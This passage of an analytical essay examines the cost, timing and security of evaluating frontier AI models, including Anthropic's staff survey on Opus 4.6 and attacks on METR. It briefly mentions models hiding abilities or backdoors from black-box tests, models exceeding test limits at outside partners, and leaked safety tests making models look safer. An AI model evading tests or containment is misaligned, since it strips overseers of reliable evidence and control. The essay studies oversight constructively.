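A test delays a release only if it takes longer than the company's other launch preparations. Suppose a company finishes training on 1 March and needs ten business days to prepare the product. Evaluating the final version during those ten days causes no delay. An evaluation that takes 20 business days delays the launch by ten, and an eight-week human trial delays it by about six weeks.

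Tests on earlier checkpoints run while training continues, so they don't have to delay anything unless their results lead the company to stop training. They still use computers and staff that the company could use for other work. The test results may also be out of date by the end of training, so the company has to test the final version as well.

But a company can do much of the slow work in advance. Evaluators could use a late checkpoint to set up access, repair broken tasks and find the right tools, then repeat the finished tests on the final version. If that went smoothly, METR's 1,000 runs might take a few days instead of two weeks. Preparing early saves less time if the last phase of training changes the model so much that evaluators have to work out again how to get the best performance from it.

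Long tests before release can also produce outdated results, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. If the developer keeps training the model during a 20-day evaluation, the version outsiders test may differ too much from the one released. The developer can freeze the model and accept the delay, or keep improving it and accept weaker evidence. Early preparation makes this choice easier because it can shorten the freeze.

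### An illustrative yearly budget

These figures can be combined into a rough budget. Suppose a company releases four major models a year and tests one checkpoint a week. Skilled staff cost $150 an hour, the rate that METR assumed for AI research work, according to The Decoder. The company uses three kinds of test:

- A cheap automated set costs $2,000. This pays for the four least expensive agent benchmarks in the Hugging Face article, at their highest prices, and four hours of staff time.
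- A middle set costs $60,000. This pays for nine agent benchmarks, run eight times each, and two people for two weeks.
- A human study costs $1.9 million, as Active Site's did.

| | One full assessment per release | Tiered plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap set | None | 52 times, $104,000 |
| Middle set | 4 times, $240,000 | Monthly and on each final version (16 times), $960,000 |
| Human study | 4 times, $7.6 million | Twice, $3.8 million |
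| Total | About $7.8 million | About $4.9 million |

The tiered plan tests far more versions for less money because it halves the number of human studies. But most companies don't run a new human study for every release. If human studies are removed from both columns, testing once per release costs $240,000 a year and the tiered plan costs about $1.06 million. The extra automated testing adds roughly $820,000 a year, which is less than half the price of one human study.

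The result is sensitive to computing costs. If the middle set needed ten times as much computing to bring out a model's full ability, the tiered plan would cost about $10 million and the full assessments about $9.1 million. The company could then run the middle set every two months, or only when the cheap set showed a jump.

The budget leaves out delay, security, expert attacks on the model and the cost of designing new tests, but it is still in line with the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, which suggests that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. A frontier company can easily afford that, but a university group or small non-profit usually can't unless companies provide free computing or governments pay.

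The talk also gives a reason not to save money by waiting. A model's new ability is most expensive to use when it first appears, and soon becomes much cheaper. An evaluator who pays the high early price can learn what many more people will later be able to afford to do with the model.

### When the tests wear out

Repeating a test is cheap only until models get nearly everything right. After that, scores can hardly rise, and evaluators need a harder test. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost an estimated $400,000 to build. If a company used it weekly for a year, the building cost would come to about $7,700 per use. If the test became too easy after three months, that would rise to about $31,000.

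Harder tests can also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a cyber benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about these flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Information about twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

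One frontier company told Canal that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the company money by moving the risk onto the software's owners, which is hard to defend after the break-ins of summer 2026.

When tests become too easy for new models and nobody has replaced them, companies have to rely on judgement. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. *Special edition* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes the company as admitting that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" for AI research. Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive the model made them, and their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%.

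In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in that survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become such a replacement within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

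The survey's wording could also have lowered the answers. In the survey, Anthropic told staff it would use the results to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people initially answered higher than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. METR had no evidence of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

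Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR based its own conclusion on its tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. A company can't get evidence from public use before it releases a model, let alone when it tests a checkpoint during development.

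The survey would take very little effort to repeat every month. But the same 16 people would be guessing about a model they might have used only briefly, and METR doubted, based on its earlier experiments, that people can estimate how AI affects their own work. METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking how efficiently Anthropic turns computing into better models, which could give earlier warning than staff opinion.

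The problem had grown by August. Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate, which made the company less confident in its assessment. The tiered plan should therefore include money for new tests. Otherwise, its 52 weekly results may all be near-perfect scores that don't show which model is more dangerous.

### How much access outsiders need

Companies also pay for outside testing by giving people access to secrets. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into three levels:

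| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Question the model and its checkpoints, read its reasoning, use versions without safety training and switch off filters | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
| 2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Large jumps in ability |
| 3, "white-box" | Also study and alter the model's internal activity, and read detailed accounts of its training data and internal tests | Step changes, or decisions that depend on the result |

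In this scheme, evaluators get at least 20 business days at the lower two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues think the second level is feasible for companies now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model at the third level.

Even the lowest level of access includes checkpoints, so a company can let outsiders test many versions of a model without showing them how it works inside. But black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, and evaluators may need deeper access to find out whether a model is hiding an ability.

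Deeper access puts more trade secrets at risk. A skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Fine-tuning can reveal ways to defeat the model's safeguards, which would help attackers if those methods leaked. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators use them through a controlled connection. They can also use temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where visitors read documents under supervision. These precautions take time from staff who may have other urgent work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

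Frequent testing spreads the cost of setting up test accounts over more tests. But the accounts also stay open longer, which gives a thief more time to find and use them.

### Two attacks on METR

METR (2026) disclosed in August that outsiders had targeted it twice that year. In March a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key to a developer's public models, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits, which the developer had given METR.

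METR did not notice the theft at first because its large evaluations regularly used huge numbers of tokens and produced odd error messages. METR was not paying for the tokens, so cost did not limit its use, and it could not set a limit on the stolen key. An evaluator that tests more often will have more of this traffic, so a theft could be harder to spot unless its monitoring also improves.

In May, attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. METR thinks they wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the same weeks, METR accidentally left open a way to query unpublished results, including some from private models. The attackers tried that route in passing but apparently did not find the fault that would have exposed the results. An independent security researcher found it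 and told METR.

METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. Its internal barriers helped, because the researcher whose server the attacker used had no access to private models or company secrets. Still, METR handles confidential information from several AI companies, and a small non-profit that tests their unreleased models may be an easier target than any of the companies.

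The attacks also took time away from testing. METR shut down almost all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated the second attack. It has since hired a head of security, planned further hires, paid for more help from consultants and added alerts for unusual spending.

### RUSI's proposals for secure access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert try to match protection to the kind of access, so that companies don't refuse all deep access just because some of it is dangerous. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops in late 2025 and on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and cybersecurity. Google supported the project.

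Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks:

- Someone steals the model.
- Someone learns enough about the company's methods to build a similar one.
- Someone tampers with the model.
- Someone gets around its safeguards.
- Someone exposes information by accident.
- Someone steals an evaluator's login details.
- An account stays open after the evaluation ends.

The report rates how much each kind of access adds to each risk. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, while asking questions and seeing test results are among the least dangerous. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make nearly every kind of access more dangerous, so the report recommends hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically and regular searches for dormant ones. It also recommends assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, which would have been a useful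 check on METR's personal servers and free credits.

RUSI proposes that the field adopt common terms for levels of access, shared standards for granting and ending access, and a way to report incidents so that everyone can update the ratings. Shared standards would help frequent testing most, because a company and an evaluator would not have to renegotiate the rules for each checkpoint. They could also let a small evaluator prove its security once for several companies, instead of separately for each.

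The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured rates of attack. The report leaves out government regulators and open models, and it concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. An expiring password would not have stopped that, so standards for evaluators should also cover how well they isolate the models they test.

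### How companies may respond

A company that knows which tests to expect can prepare for them, and frequent testing gives it more practice. Cisco's Amin Karbasi told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, developers may be training on it. Questions can also get into training data by accident, through saved conversations or published results. METR therefore requires providers of open models not to keep any data when it runs its private tasks.

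Each use of a private test is another chance for it to leak. If the chance were 0.5% per use, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 2% with four uses and about 23% with 52. The 0.5% figure is invented, but the way the risk grows is a good reason to keep some tests out of the weekly set and use them only for important decisions.

The harm from leaked test questions depends on what the test measures. If a model was trained on the questions in a hacking test, its score will probably be too high, which may cause a false alarm but won't hide a danger. But if it was trained on the questions in a test of honesty or refusal, it may look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore guard tests of a model's tendencies more closely than tests of its abilities.

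A company could also test many checkpoints and present the most reassuring result. Suppose a model has crossed a danger threshold, and each test has a 10% chance of failing to detect it. If the company tests ten similar checkpoints and the errors are independent, at least one will seem safe 65% of the time. Outsiders can prevent this by requiring a record of every test, including tests of versions the company did not choose.

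Heavy requirements at release may also encourage companies to keep their models internal. If a rule applies only to public models, a company can avoid the cost and delay by using a model only for its own research. A few million dollars would hardly influence that choice at a large company, but months of delay might. The incentive is probably strongest for models that are more useful for research than for customers, like the one Anthropic described in August. That model is evidence that companies keep some models internal, but not that testing rules are the reason.

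Companies need to sell models to pay for their research, which limits how much they can avoid testing by keeping models internal. A rule that required similar tests for internal use would remove most of the remaining incentive to do so. The tiered plan makes such a rule easier to follow because companies already test their checkpoints, whether or not they plan to release them. The rule would be hardest on small developers, which pay nearly as much per test as large ones but have less revenue.

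Outside evaluators rely mostly on access that companies grant voluntarily, so a company that finds monthly visits expensive can offer fewer of them, or slower connections. A legal right of access would protect evaluators from this, but they would still need enough money, staff and security to use it.
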